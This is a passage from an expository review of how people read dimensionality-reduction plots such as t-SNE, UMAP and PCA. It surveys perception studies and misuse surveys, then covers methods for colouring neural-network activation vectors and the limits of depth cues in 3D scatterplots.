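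Even the good scores come from favourable conditions. Xia and colleagues chose datasets whose classes were visibly separate in at least one projection. They also told 20 other people the number and sizes of the classes, then had them choose the settings for the eight methods that needed tuning. Someone plotting activation vectors to find unknown groups has no such help, so 89% is probably too optimistic for that purpose.

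Class labels are also an imperfect way to score people's answers. If a class really consists of two separate groups, a person who correctly selects both gets a lower score, because only the larger one counts.

Xia and colleagues compared people's answers only with the original data, so these scores combine readers' mistakes with errors introduced by the projection. If cluster B is nearest to A in the data but the projection puts C nearer, a careful reader will select C and be marked wrong. Researchers could separate the two kinds of error by also calculating which cluster is nearest in the plot. Readers who choose a different cluster have misread the plot, and any other wrong answers come from the projection. The projections probably caused many of the distance errors, since people judge positions fairly well and several of these methods make little attempt to preserve long distances.

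### What makes dots look like a cluster

A visible cluster has no single definition. *A Taxonomy of Visual Cluster Separation Factors* (Sedlmair, Tatu and colleagues, 2012) groups the relevant properties under scale, distances between points, shape and position. These properties interact. A gap of ten pixels is obvious between two groups whose dots are two pixels apart, but looks like ordinary spacing if the dots are ten pixels apart. People can also see a long curved band of dots as one group, even when its ends are farther from each other than from a neighbouring group.

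Automatic measures often miss what people see. One common measure, distance consistency, counts the dots that are closer to the centre of their own class than to any other class's centre. Suppose one class forms a ring and another forms a blob in the middle of it. People immediately see two groups, but the measure cannot separate them because both classes have the same centre. The measure also gives an almost perfect score when a straight line divides a single round blob into two classes, even though there is no gap and nobody would see two clusters without the colours.

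Sedlmair and colleagues tested two established separation measures on more than 800 scatterplots, with two of the team judging whether the results were plausible. The measures failed in over half the cases, and in over two-thirds of those with real data. Two people's judgement is a weak standard, but the failure rate is too high to be explained by a few borderline plots.

Local measures seem to match human judgement better. Xia and colleagues cite work by Michaël Aupetit and Sedlmair, who found that the share of a dot's neighbours belonging to its own class, averaged over all dots, was the best predictor of whether people saw the classes as separate. This measure scores the ring and the blob as separate, because the nearest neighbours of a ring dot are other ring dots. It also gives a high score when a projection breaks one class into several islands, so a high score doesn't show that the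 islands exist in the data.

*Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction*, a thesis chapter, examines how distortions in projection plots affect viewers. In one example, t-SNE drew a star-shaped pyramid as several small clusters and placed three widely separated groups close together. In the experiment, people recruited online saw a flat picture beside a tour (an animation of many linear projections) and decided whether both showed the same data. Each dataset had three clusters in four dimensions, and the distance between them varied.

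UMAP and t-SNE represented these distances very differently, so people interpreted the same data differently. This design does not rely on class labels, but a person may answer "same" after recognising just one unusual shape. It therefore tests whether two displays look compatible, and only indirectly whether people understand the data.

### Agreement among experts and novices

Papers that introduce a projection method often put its picture beside those of older methods and leave readers to see that it is better. Lewis, Van der Maaten and de Sa (2012), in *A Behavioral Investigation of Dimensionality Reduction*, tested whether people agree in such comparisons. They showed people nine projections of the same dataset and asked for the two most useful and the least useful, without defining "useful". They used seven datasets and recruited five experts and 31 undergraduates. About half of the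 undergraduates also saw a description and samples of the data.

Lewis and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The experts scored 0.39, the uninformed novices −0.28 and the informed novices −0.40. The researchers concluded that the novices disagreed more than they would have by choosing at random.

However, the negative figures cannot be ordinary Fleiss' kappas. With n raters, kappa cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), because a large group choosing among three ratings cannot all disagree with one another. For 15 raters the minimum is about −0.07. Lewis and colleagues must have used a different formula or made a mistake, so the size of the novices' disagreement is uncertain.

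The study's other results still suggest a real difference between experts and novices. The experts' positive choices had a correlation of 0.41 with trustworthiness, the measure of false neighbours, while the correlation for both groups of novices was slightly below zero. Informed novices tended to choose plots that filled the space. The experts therefore seem to have had some sense of which plots were faithful, though 0.41 is modest and all five experts came from the same institution.

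Knowing the data sometimes changed people's choices. The "Swiss roll" is a standard test dataset in which points lie on a smoothly rolled-up sheet. Novices who knew the data had this shape were much more likely to reject a t-SNE picture that broke the sheet into clumps.

In *DumbleDR*, Morariu, Bibal and colleagues (2021) replaced the dots with small images to give people more information about the data. They asked 54 people to choose good and misleading projections of 11 image collections. People generally disagreed more about the collections they found harder. Disagreement ranged from 11% for photographs of common objects, which 83% rated easy, to 24% for buildings in Oxford, which 61% rated hard.

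With images, people can check whether neighbours look alike, which they cannot do with dots alone. The two studies measured agreement differently, so comparing them doesn't show how much the images helped. For activation vectors, the equivalent would be to show the input text or image beside each dot.

### The preference for separate clusters

After the four tasks, Xia and colleagues asked people to rank the 12 projections of each dataset. A projection scored 12 points for first place and one for last. UMAP averaged 9.26 and t-SNE 8.60, well ahead of PCA at 5.86 and multidimensional scaling at 5.16. NMF came last with 4.53.

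These preferences were a reasonable guide to how precisely people could find clusters with a method (the correlation across methods was 0.73), but a poorer guide to other tasks. NMF was the least popular method but almost the most precise for comparing distances. t-SNE was the second most popular but did significantly worse on distances than NPE, a linear method that ranked eighth in popularity.

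However, Xia and colleagues told people to rank the pictures by how well each one separated clusters, so the ranking doesn't show that people would prefer such plots without that instruction.

Lewis and colleagues did not specify a criterion and got a different result. In their second experiment, people chose among nine t-SNE pictures of each dataset, made by varying a setting so that some were more clumped than others. Novices overwhelmingly picked the most clumped pictures as the least useful. Experts preferred clumped pictures for some datasets and smooth ones for others. So not everyone prefers clean clusters, and the preference may partly come from experience with this kind of plot.

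*Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (Doh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that practitioners favoured visually interesting projections over ones that were faithful to the data. This bias was stronger when colours showed the class labels and when people had less time to look.

A preference for clean gaps is especially harmful when someone can choose among many pictures. An analyst who tries 20 combinations of settings and keeps the picture with the cleanest gaps will tend to pick the one that exaggerates them most. All 20 may be legitimate outputs of the method, but a reader who sees only the chosen one cannot tell how unusual it was.

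### What counts as misuse

Interviews suggest that this kind of selection is common. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners for *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a clear or attractive picture, and four did so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP partly because they feared that reviewers would criticise a less familiar method, and two had asked ChatGPT to recommend a method.

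Jeon and colleagues also reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the use of interactive pictures to analyse data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31, and 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. They define misuse as using a method to study a kind of structure that it does not aim to preserve. By their classification, t-SNE and UMAP suit finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. PCA and multidimensional scaling suit judging distances between points, distances between clusters, the density of clusters, and how far apart labelled classes are.

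Researchers usually used suitable methods for the first three tasks but did so much less often for the other four. t-SNE was misused the most times overall, while UMAP was misused in the largest share of its uses. Jeon and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at papers published after well-known guides to t-SNE in 2016 and UMAP in 2019.

The definition is sensible, but Jeon and colleagues could apply it only roughly, judging each use by the name of the method, because almost none of the papers reported their settings. They therefore treated a t-SNE picture with extra attraction and a PCA start the same as one with default attraction and a random start, although the first may show the overall arrangement much better. They also counted PCA as suitable for comparing distances between clusters regardless of how much variance it explained. PCA explained only 6.6% of the variance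 in the Wikipedia paragraphs that de Bodt and colleagues plotted.

Some of the evidence behind the classification is also weak. Xia and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that methods such as PCA let people compare cluster distances more accurately, but Jeon and colleagues cite their study as confirming it. In that study, UMAP had the highest precision, though NMF and PCA had higher recall. Jeon and colleagues also cite the study to support using t-SNE and UMAP to find outliers, but its closest task was to decide which cluster a borderline dot belonged to. In the fraud example from Bergam and colleagues, PCA was the better method for finding outliers.

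The count of misuse also includes papers whose conclusions may be correct. An analyst may notice a large gap in a t-SNE plot, check it in the original data and report only the checked result. Jeon and colleagues would still count this as misuse if the paper presented the plot as a way to compare distances. By the same standard, about half of the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were also misuse. Analysts therefore seem to have a general habit of choosing a method without considering the task, and t-SNE and UMAP are prominent largely because so many people use them.

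They also interviewed eight researchers who study projection methods, and all agreed that misuse persists. Five blamed convenience, because t-SNE and UMAP have well-maintained software and alternatives are harder to find and run. This would help explain why published warnings have had little visible effect.

### Why another survey found mostly PCA

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern outside computer science. They used two samples that measure different things. The larger contains 21,249 publications from 2013 to 2023 that cite a paper introducing a projection method. They excluded computer science, mathematics and engineering. t-SNE, PCA and UMAP were the three most cited methods in this sample.

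The smaller sample, which was read closely, consists of 71 papers: 20 in biology, 20 in chemistry, 17 in business and 14 in physics. All of them included a picture of projected data, and PCA was by far the most common method.

Citation counts probably understate the use of PCA, because it is so old and familiar that many authors use it without citing its original paper. The smaller sample also weights the four sciences about equally, while biology contributes the most papers to the larger sample. Nonlinear methods are more common in biology and chemistry than in business and physics.

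Jeon and colleagues surveyed papers that mostly present tools for exploring data, while Cashman and colleagues read papers by scientists who wanted to show a result, often that a new measurement could distinguish groups they already knew about. PCA is convenient for showing such a result because its axes have a definite meaning and the picture is easy to reproduce. None of the 71 papers Cashman and colleagues read used the kind of interactive analysis that visualization researchers often build into their tools.

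Among papers that reported the number of dimensions in their data, the average was 2,186 in biology and 751 in chemistry, but only 19 in business and 12 in physics. PCA can often show much of a 12-dimensional dataset in two dimensions. Activation vectors are closer in dimensionality to the biology data, so PCA's popularity across all four fields is little reason to prefer it for activations.

Cashman and colleagues also recorded how researchers interpreted their own plots. Researchers compared several clusters in 65% of the papers, gave meaning to whole regions or directions of the plot in 48%, and discussed outliers in only 7%. Comparing clusters is thus very common, although people did little better than chance when Xia and colleagues asked them to find the nearest cluster.

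Some authors mistakenly measured distances between clusters in nonlinear projections that do not preserve them. Others relied on PCA to find clusters, although Xia and colleagues found UMAP and t-SNE much more accurate for that task. Whether PCA or t-SNE appears to be the main source of error therefore depends partly on which papers and tasks a survey covers.

### Remedies for projection errors and reading errors

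A projection error is a mismatch between the picture and the data, such as a false neighbour, a missing neighbour or a gap that is too wide. A reading error is a mistake about what the picture shows or what conclusions it can support. Some authors in Cashman and colleagues' sample divided a projection into four quadrants and treated them as four clusters. A more accurate projection would not have prevented this, because the borders came from the axes rather than the dots.

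In practice, it is often hard to separate errors in a projection from errors in reading it. If t-SNE puts two distant clusters side by side, the projection has distorted the distance between them. A reader who concludes that the clusters are similar has also made a mistake, because t-SNE is not guaranteed to preserve that distance. Correcting either the distortion or the reading would prevent the false conclusion.

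The best way to reduce projection errors is to match the method to the task and measure what the projection has lost. For example, densMAP modifies UMAP to preserve differences in how tightly points are packed. Other tools show where a projection is wrong. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017) evaluates one that lets the user select a point and colours the others by how close they are to it in the original data. If a point on the other side of the plot has the colour of a close neighbour, the projection has separated points that are close together in the original data.

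*Navigating High Dimensional Backstage*, a guide to research on reliable projections, distinguishes tools that show distortions from systems that help people understand a particular method. A short explanation of the method can correct misunderstandings that a map of distortions cannot, such as the belief that the horizontal axis of a UMAP plot has a fixed meaning.

Many people need help reading projections. *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?*, an interactive guide to reading them, cites Sedlmair and colleagues' survey of 22 people who had used projection methods for data analysis. Thirteen had struggled and six had failed.

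Some reading errors are easy to prevent, for example by leaving the axis marks off a t-SNE or UMAP plot and labelling its clusters directly. Analysts can also fix the settings before seeing any plots, or report how many settings they tried. The results of Doh and colleagues suggest that analysts might choose better projections if they hid the class colours while choosing and took more time, though nobody seems to have tested this.

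Jeon and colleagues suggest software that adjusts the settings automatically but leaves the choice of method to the user. This would make it harder to choose a plot for its looks. The result would also depend on the quality score that the software tries to improve, and Machado and colleagues showed that a bad plot can get a good score. Jeon and colleagues also worry that full automation would remove people's reason to learn how the methods work.

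Some researchers have run t-tests, which check whether two groups have different averages, on coordinates produced by PCA. The results can be misleading because PCA derived those coordinates from the same data. Researchers can instead use tests designed for this situation, or test a hypothesis on new data that wasn't used to choose the projection.

Readers often don't need a plot to compare distances between clusters. Ten groups of activation vectors form only 45 pairs, so a small table beside the plot can list the average distance for each pair, calculated from the original vectors.

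## Turning activation vectors into colours

The colour of each point in a plot of activations can show something a person knows about the input, or additional information from the activation vector itself. If the points already have natural positions, as the parts of a photograph do, colour alone can represent the vector.

### Colour by known label

The simplest method is to compute the positions without labels, then colour each point by its label. If the colours occupy different regions, the activations vary with the labelled property. If the colours mix, either the activations hardly depend on that property or the projection has lost the difference.

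*Deep ViT Features as Dense Visual Descriptors* (Amir, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) used this method to compare two vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and compute an activation vector for each patch at every layer. One network had learned to classify images from labels, and the other, DINO, had learned without labels. Amir and colleagues made a t-SNE plot for each network from 50 pictures of five kinds of animal, colouring each dot by body part and giving each kind of animal its own symbol. DINO's dots grouped mainly by body part, while the classifier's grouped mostly by animal. The result is more convincing than a plot coloured by body part alone because these plots could have shown grouping by either body part or animal.

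Label colours can also make weak separation look strong. Suppose two equally large classes, one red and one blue, have normal distributions with the same spread and averages one standard deviation apart. One side of the plot looks mostly red and the other mostly blue, but the best dividing line classifies only 69% of the points correctly. At two standard deviations, accuracy rises to 84%, yet the combined distribution still has a single hump. The colours show a real difference in averages that grey dots would hide, but a reader can easily mistake it for two clusters. Showing the same plot in grey helps, as does reporting how well a classifier separates the classes using the full vectors of new inputs.

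### Colour by cluster

When the vectors have no labels, an algorithm can group them. K-means, for example, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. Amir and colleagues ran it on patches from many images together, so the same part of an animal's face could have the same colour in every picture.

The clusters that determine colour can be computed in more dimensions than the plot shows. *vividRGB* (2026) reduces the 768 numbers for each image patch to 16 PCA scores, then assigns each patch to one of six centres in those 16 dimensions. Groups that overlap on the screen can therefore still have different colours. If an analyst clusters the plot's two-dimensional coordinates instead, the colours only repeat what the positions already show.

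K-means returns as many clusters as the user asks for, even from a single smooth cloud. The colours also change abruptly at cluster boundaries. A vector 1.00 from one centre and 1.01 from another gets the same colour as a vector exactly at the first centre.

*ReCoCo* (2026) has a similar problem with prototypes, which are learned categories that its network assigns to patches with probabilities. It colours each patch by its most probable prototype. In pictures from an older network, iBOT, the colours change from one patch to the next even within an object. The new network's colours are clearly more consistent, with one or two covering each object and recurring on objects of the same class in other images. But the map can't show how confident the assignments are, so a patch with probabilities of 51% and 49% looks the same as one with 99% and 1%.

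### Three principal components as red, green and blue

The best-known colour pictures of activations come from vision transformers, especially DINO and its successors. The method runs PCA on the vectors of all the patches and uses the first three scores as amounts of red, green and blue light. Each score z first needs rescaling:

amount of light = (z − low) / (high − low)

*Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* (2026) sets "low" and "high" to the 1st and 99th percentiles of each component. This prevents a few extreme patches from squeezing all the others into a narrow range of colours. Results below 0 or above 1 must be clipped to 0 or 1, which removes the differences between the extreme patches.

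Suppose each vector has four numbers, the average vector is zero, and PCA has found the directions (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. Scores run from −4 to 4 on the first component and from −2 to 2 on the other two. Three vectors then get these colours, with 255 as full strength:

| Vector | Three scores | Red, green, blue | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 2, 4) | 4, −2, −2 | 255, 0, 0 | red |
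| (−2, 0, −4, −2) | −4, 2, −2 | 0, 255, 0 | green |
| (0, 0, 2, −2) | 0, 0, 2 | 128, 128, 255 | pale blue |

A fourth vector, (2, −2, 0, 0), also has scores of 0, 0 and 2, so it gets the same pale blue as (0, 0, 2, −2). The two vectors are 4 apart, but they differ only along (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, which is not used for colour. A difference of 4 along the second component would have taken the green light from zero to full strength.

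Such matches are common in real data. If three components hold 30% of the variance and the rest vary independently of them, the vectors of two patches with identical colours are typically 84% as far apart as those of two random patches (√0.7 ≈ 0.84). Within one picture, matching colours are therefore weak evidence that two vectors are alike, although different colours do mean that the vectors differ.

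*TIPSv2* (2026) concludes from a match of this kind that its model focuses more on meaning than DINOv3, the latest DINO model. In the paper's pictures of DINOv3 features, backpacks look much like the people wearing them, while in those of TIPSv2 features they are clearly distinct. The pictures show that this distinction affects TIPSv2's leading components. But DINOv3 may represent it just as reliably in its fourth or a later component, which the pictures don't show. Training a classifier on the full vectors could test this.

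### Choices behind a PCA colour picture

The first component often separates the main object from the background. Amir and colleagues therefore showed it on its own and used the second to fourth components for the colours. In *DINOv2*, Oquab and colleagues (2023) removed the background by dropping every patch with a negative score on the first component, then coloured the remaining patches. Matching parts of related objects got matching colours despite changes in pose and style, although nobody had trained the network to recognise parts.

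Colours are comparable between images only if the images share one PCA. *LeAVJEPA* (2026) fits a single PCA to four video clips of each musical instrument, so a colour represents the same direction in all four, and a piano keyboard keeps its colour from clip to clip. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) uses a separate PCA for every image in one comparison of several networks, so red can represent a different direction in each image. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) fits one PCA per network, which makes colours comparable between images but not between the two networks it compares.

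PCA also leaves the sign of each component arbitrary, and nothing determines which component should be red. With eight combinations of signs and six ways to assign the components to red, green and blue, the same scores can produce 48 pictures. The developers of DINOv3 looked at all 48 and published the one they found most visually compelling. The choice can make differences in the scores easier to see, because green light contributes far more to lightness than blue, but it can't create differences that the scores don't contain. A fair comparison between networks requires the same search for each one.

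*Perception Encoder* (Bolya et al., 2025) found that the standard method can hide the structure it is meant to show. The paper's network represents each patch with 1,536 numbers and stores information about the whole image in a few patches, which the paper calls global tokens. These differ so much from the other patches that they take up much of the three components, and the rest of the picture looks like noise.

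Their remedy is to blur the grid of vectors slightly, average the blurred and original versions, and run PCA on the result. This hardly changes smooth regions, but with their settings an isolated spike keeps only about 60% of its height and about 38% of its contribution to the variance. In one of their images, this revealed background tiles that had been invisible. They point out that the original vectors already contained this information. But blurring also makes neighbouring patches more alike, so the smoothness of the picture is poor evidence that the network's own features are smooth.

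Bolya and colleagues also replaced red, green and blue with lightness, colourfulness and hue, partly for looks and partly because gradual changes in the scores then look more gradual. But when colourfulness is near zero, the patch is grey and the component assigned to hue can't be seen.

It is safer to also show each component separately. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches* puts the usual colour picture beside eight smaller ones, each showing a single component on a scale from blue to red. The viewer can read each score without unmixing colours, and can see five components that the combined picture leaves out.

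### Why images suit this method better than text

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer of a vision network as a cube of numbers. Two axes give the position in the input image, and the third lists the channels, which are detectors that the network runs at every position. A scatterplot uses position to show two numbers from each activation vector, but a coloured image uses it to show where in the input image the vector came from. That leaves only the three dimensions of colour to show the vector itself.

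In return, the layout has no projection error, and the viewer can compare it directly with the photograph. Small colour differences are also easier to see, because the coloured patches are usually larger than scatterplot dots and often touch patches of a similar colour.

Colours that match the outlines of objects are weak evidence of what a network has learned, because the raw pixels of a photograph already follow those outlines and even an untrained network would probably preserve some of them. Vision transformers also receive the location of each patch. Amir and colleagues found that the early layers mostly represent location, so a smooth change of colour across the picture may have little to do with its content. Comparing two networks, or two layers, on the same photograph is more informative than judging a single picture.

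The pictures can also look more detailed than they are. In LocaLeJEPA, a 128 × 128 pixel image produces only a 16 × 16 grid of vectors. *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* enlarges its grids to the size of the image by blending neighbouring colours, which creates intermediate colours that don't correspond to any activation vector.

Text has an order but no fixed two-dimensional layout like that of an image. A researcher can colour the background of each word, but the words above and below it depend on the width of the page. Neighbouring words such as "the" and "dog" also have very different roles, whereas neighbouring patches of a photograph usually belong to the same object. The colours are therefore unlikely to form regions with outlines that a reader could check. The clouds of Osman and colleagues, with one vector per passage, have no natural layout. Sound presents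 a similar difficulty, and LeAVJEPA, which processes both sound and video, leaves its audio tokens uncoloured.

Coloured text still works well for a single quantity, such as the strength of one feature at each word.

### Groups with their own hues

People cannot easily separate a colour into its red, green and blue parts. Olah and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the activations into a few groups and giving each group a hue. They flattened the cube into a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximated it with NMF, the factorisation without negative numbers that Xia and colleagues also tested:

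A ≈ S × C

Here A is the table of activations, S lists the strength of each group at each position, and C lists each group's pattern of channels. Suppose an "ear" group has the pattern (1, 2, 0) and a "grass" group has the pattern (0, 1, 3). A position with an "ear" strength of 2 and a "grass" strength of 1 has the activation vector 2 × (1, 2, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 5, 3). Groups can only add to one another, whereas one PCA component can cancel part of another. Olah and colleagues found that this restriction made the groups seem more independent and meaningful, although it takes more groups to represent the activations equally well.

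The viewer sees each group as a coloured area that is brighter where the group is stronger. A generated image beside it shows what the group responds to. One example uses six groups for a photograph of a dog and a cat, and estimates how much each group affected the network's output. Two of the groups each raised the score for "Labrador retriever" by about 3.75 and slightly lowered the score for "tiger cat". The estimate is only a linear approximation, but it connects the coloured areas to the network's output, which a PCA picture doesn't do.

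Overlapping groups are hard to read because their colours mix. With six evenly spaced hues, a place where the red and green groups are both strong can look yellow, which is also another group's hue. Hovering over a group to see it alone solves this on a screen, but not in print.

The same hue can also mean different things in different images, because Olah and colleagues compute new groups for every image. Their code assigns hues from left to right, according to where in the image each group is strongest, so moving the dog to the other side of the picture could change its colour.

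*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies a related method to language models. The method requires only one of the two tables to be non-negative, so it can handle negative activations. Shafran et al. found that related features reuse the same combinations of neurons.

### Choosing the colours by hand in ndisp

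The tools in ndisp, a student project described on LessWrong, let a person decide what the colours mean. The project's author wants to extend people's ability to think about high-dimensional shapes, and applied the tools to a network that moves a mouse through a maze towards cheese. The tools colour a layer's grid, in which each position has its own activation vector, with 64 numbers in the first layer.

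The first tool, PixCol, groups the vectors by hierarchical clustering. Pointing at one position highlights all the others in its cluster, and clicking gives the cluster a colour and a name. The author then sent the colours to a rotatable scatterplot of the same vectors and used it to find and correct mistakes in the clustering. The first layer only detects edges, but the author thought the result was much clearer than the usual pictures of single channels.

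Handles for rotating single axes became unusable at 64 dimensions, so users could instead select a set of points and drag their average. In informal trials of an earlier ten-dimensional version, untrained users could find patterns, though few realised that the plot had ten dimensions. The university's policies did not allow the group to keep the data.

The author later abandoned fixed clusters for two other methods. RGB-projection treats directions as meaningful. The user picks two positions in the grid, with activation vectors a and b, and the program measures how far every other vector x lies along the line through them:

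t = (x − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

This gives 0 at a and 1 at b. Each vector's value of t, relative to those of all the other vectors, sets its amount of red, and two more pairs set green and blue. In the four-number example above, choosing the two pale blue vectors as a and b would give them different levels of red, because the line between them is the direction that PCA left out. However, the user has to suspect a difference before choosing the pair. The three lines also don't have to be at right angles, so two of the colours may show nearly the same thing.

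The hyperbrush treats nearness as meaningful. The user picks a colour and clicks on a position with vector a, and the program paints every position whose vector is within a chosen radius of a:

|x − a| ≤ r

One click can therefore colour distant parts of the maze if their activations are similar. The user can click repeatedly at the edge of the painted set to follow a curved structure that no single line would capture.

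ReCoCo's similarity maps resemble the hyperbrush but are less interactive. They colour every patch by how closely its vector points in the same direction as that of one chosen patch. With iBOT, high similarity stays near the chosen patch, while with ReCoCo it spreads over the whole object and to other objects of the same class. The hyperbrush and the similarity maps both use every number in the vectors, so they don't discard components as PCA does, but the viewer learns about only one vector from each click or map.

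The author believed that colouring a distribution by hand in this way was original, and asked readers for similar ideas. Painting points in one view and finding them in another is much older, and *dtour* (2026) credits the programs XGobi and GGobi with pioneering it. The newer part seems to be a brush that spreads through activation space from a click on the network's grid.

The project's author calls the results too subjective to strongly support any specific conclusion. The hyperbrush pictures looked clearer, but the author wondered whether this reflected a better technique or wishful thinking. RGB-projection colours every position at once, which the author thought made it harder to fool oneself. The hyperbrush pictures are also extreme simplifications, since one colour may cover several distinct kinds of activation.

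The pictures suggested that the network might simplify the maze layer by layer, for instance by filling in dead ends. But the author had already formed this hypothesis during the earlier clustering work, so a picture that seems to fit it is weak evidence.

The tools also failed to show cheese in the activations of a network that steers a mouse through mazes, although other researchers had found it there. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, computed a "cheese vector" by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations during a run, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. ndisp's author looked for the cheese in hyperbrush colours of the same layer, did not find it, and concluded that the tools were probably at fault.

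This failure has two likely causes. The cheese vector is the difference between two runs, while a hyperbrush picture shows only one run. The information about the cheese may also be too small a part of each position's vector. Suppose a layer has 100 channels and two ordinary positions differ by 1 in each, so the distance between them is 10. If the cheese raises the difference in one channel from 1 to 5, the distance rises only to 11.1, and a brush wide enough to cover ordinary variation would almost cover the cheese as well. Turner and colleagues did find that only certain channels track the cheese, and that changing all of those channels steered the mouse better than changing one.

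### Two-dimensional colour maps

A two-dimensional colour map gives every place in a flat plot its own colour. If x and y run from 0 to 1 across and up the plot, a simple version is

red = 1 − x, green = y, blue = x

The bottom corners are then red and blue, and the top corners are yellow and cyan. On the original plot, the colours only repeat the positions, but they become useful when each point keeps its colour in a second plot. If the second plot has the same arrangement, the colours still change smoothly across it. If points that were far apart in the original are now close together, different colours appear side by side.

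dtour uses this method to compare four language models that had each turned the titles and abstracts of three million papers into vectors. Each paper's colour shows its position in a UMAP plot for one model, SPECTER2. In the plot for a newer model, F2LLM, one compact cluster contains papers that are widely scattered in the SPECTER2 plot. About 84% of the roughly 1,200 papers selected from this cluster are on physics education. F2LLM seems to group them by writing style, while SPECTER2 places them with other papers on their various subjects.

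UMAP can place neighbouring points far apart, so mixed colours alone don't prove that two models disagree. Here the same papers were also scattered in the plots for two other models, and reading the papers suggested a plausible reason. A colour map like this is coarse, because people can name only about a dozen combinations of hue and saturation. It can show that a group came from many regions, but not exactly where each point was.

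### Colour that shows projection errors

Colour can also mark where a projection is wrong. The review by Jeon and colleagues includes several such displays, dating back to at least 2007. One approach colours each point by an error score, such as the share of its neighbours that are false or missing. Another, described earlier, colours every point by its distance in the original space from a point the user selects.

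The six points on two shelves, introduced earlier to explain trustworthiness, show how the second approach works. On the flattened line they appear in the order A, D, B, E, C, F. If the user selects A, its true distances to D, B, E, C and F are 20.0, 4, 21.9, 10 and 23.3. When shorter distances get darker colours, B and C are darker than their neighbours, which shows that flattening has interleaved two separate sets.

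The distances must come from the original vectors. *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos* uses coloured error maps to compare predicted activations with the true ones, but only after PCA has reduced both to three numbers. If a network predicted (0, 0, 2, −2) where the truth was (2, −2, 0, 0), such a map would show no error.

Error colours also replace label or component colours, so an analyst who wants to see both needs two copies of the plot or a button that switches the colouring.

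### What colour adds to position

Colour adds little information when it comes from the same components as position. If the first two principal components place the dots and the first three set red, green and blue, then red and green only repeat the positions. Only the third component is new, and it controls blue, which contributes least to lightness. Using the third, fourth and fifth components for colour would show three new components instead of one.

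For the Wikipedia paragraphs plotted by de Bodt and colleagues, the first two components explain 6.6% of the variance. The second explains at most half of that, 3.3%, and no later component can explain more than the second. Adding three more components can therefore raise the total to at most 16.5%.

Colouring dots by components that their positions don't already show helps most where the dots overlap. In de Bodt and colleagues' plot of human genotypes, colouring the dots by the third component would reveal the group that the first two hide, without another plot.

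Position and colour can also come from different methods. If t-SNE places the dots and PCA colours them, a sharp change of colour across a gap is some evidence that the gap reflects a large difference in the data. If the colours change smoothly across the gap, the gap may be a by-product of t-SNE, although the two sides could still differ in principal components that the colours don't show.

Colour adds the most when it shows something that the positions did not use, such as a label, or when the positions come from outside the vectors, as in a coloured photograph. A match between colour and position is then more informative, because the two could have disagreed. How much readers gain in practice is unclear. A direct test would show people the same projection in grey, coloured by the components already used for position, and coloured by new components, then count how many known groups they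 find in each version. Ware and Beatty's 1988 comparison of clusters in colour and space is close to this test, but it did not involve neural networks.

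## A third spatial axis, on screens and in headsets

Colour can show up to three extra numbers on a flat plot, and depth can show one more. In a PCA plot, a third axis shows the third component. In a t-SNE or UMAP plot, it gives the method somewhat more room to keep neighbours together. But the image in each eye is flat, so people must infer depth from indirect cues, and a cloud of dots provides very few.

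### How people see depth

Some depth cues work even in a photograph. Near objects hide parts of farther ones (occlusion). Perspective makes farther objects look smaller and parallel lines seem to converge. Shading shows how a surface curves, and shadows help show where an object stands.

Stereo vision relies on the slightly different views of the two eyes. The eyes are about 6.3 cm apart, so their lines of sight to an object at distance d meet at an angle, in radians, of roughly

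angle = 6.3 cm / d

The angle between the two eyes' lines of sight is 3.6 degrees for an object one metre away and 1.8 degrees for an object two metres away. The brain uses the difference between these angles, the disparity, to judge which object is nearer. Disparity shrinks quickly with distance. Two objects 10 and 11 metres away are also a metre apart, but their disparity is only 0.03 degrees.

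When people step sideways, near objects shift across their view more than far ones, which is called motion parallax. Turning an object has a similar effect, because its near and far parts move in opposite directions.

A headset provides both stereo vision and motion parallax, but it shows depth less finely than width. *Visual Cue Effects on a Classification Accuracy Estimation Task in Immersive Scatterplots* (Yang, Tompkin and colleagues, 2022) used a plot about one metre across in a virtual room, centred 1.6 metres from the viewer. The plot was about 735 pixels wide, but by the formula above, the disparity between its front and back was only 1.5 degrees, or about 32 pixels. Smoothing the edges of the dots can show shifts of less than a pixel, but movement helps more, because a sideways step of 63 cm gives the viewer two views from points ten times as far apart as the eyes.

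### Why a cloud of dots is a hard case

*Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices* (Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory, 2013) describes clouds of unconnected points as perhaps one of the worst cases for a 3D display. Tiny dots have no visible surface to shade, and shadows from thousands of them would be useless. Dots in a sparse cloud hardly overlap, so occlusion doesn't show which are nearer, while in a dense cloud the outer dots hide the inner ones. Perspective makes near dots larger, but the difference is hard to see when dots are only a few pixels wide. The cloud also has no connecting lines that could show depth by converging.

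A still picture of a 3D cloud on a screen is little more than a flat projection from one angle, so two dots that appear side by side may be at opposite ends of the depth axis.

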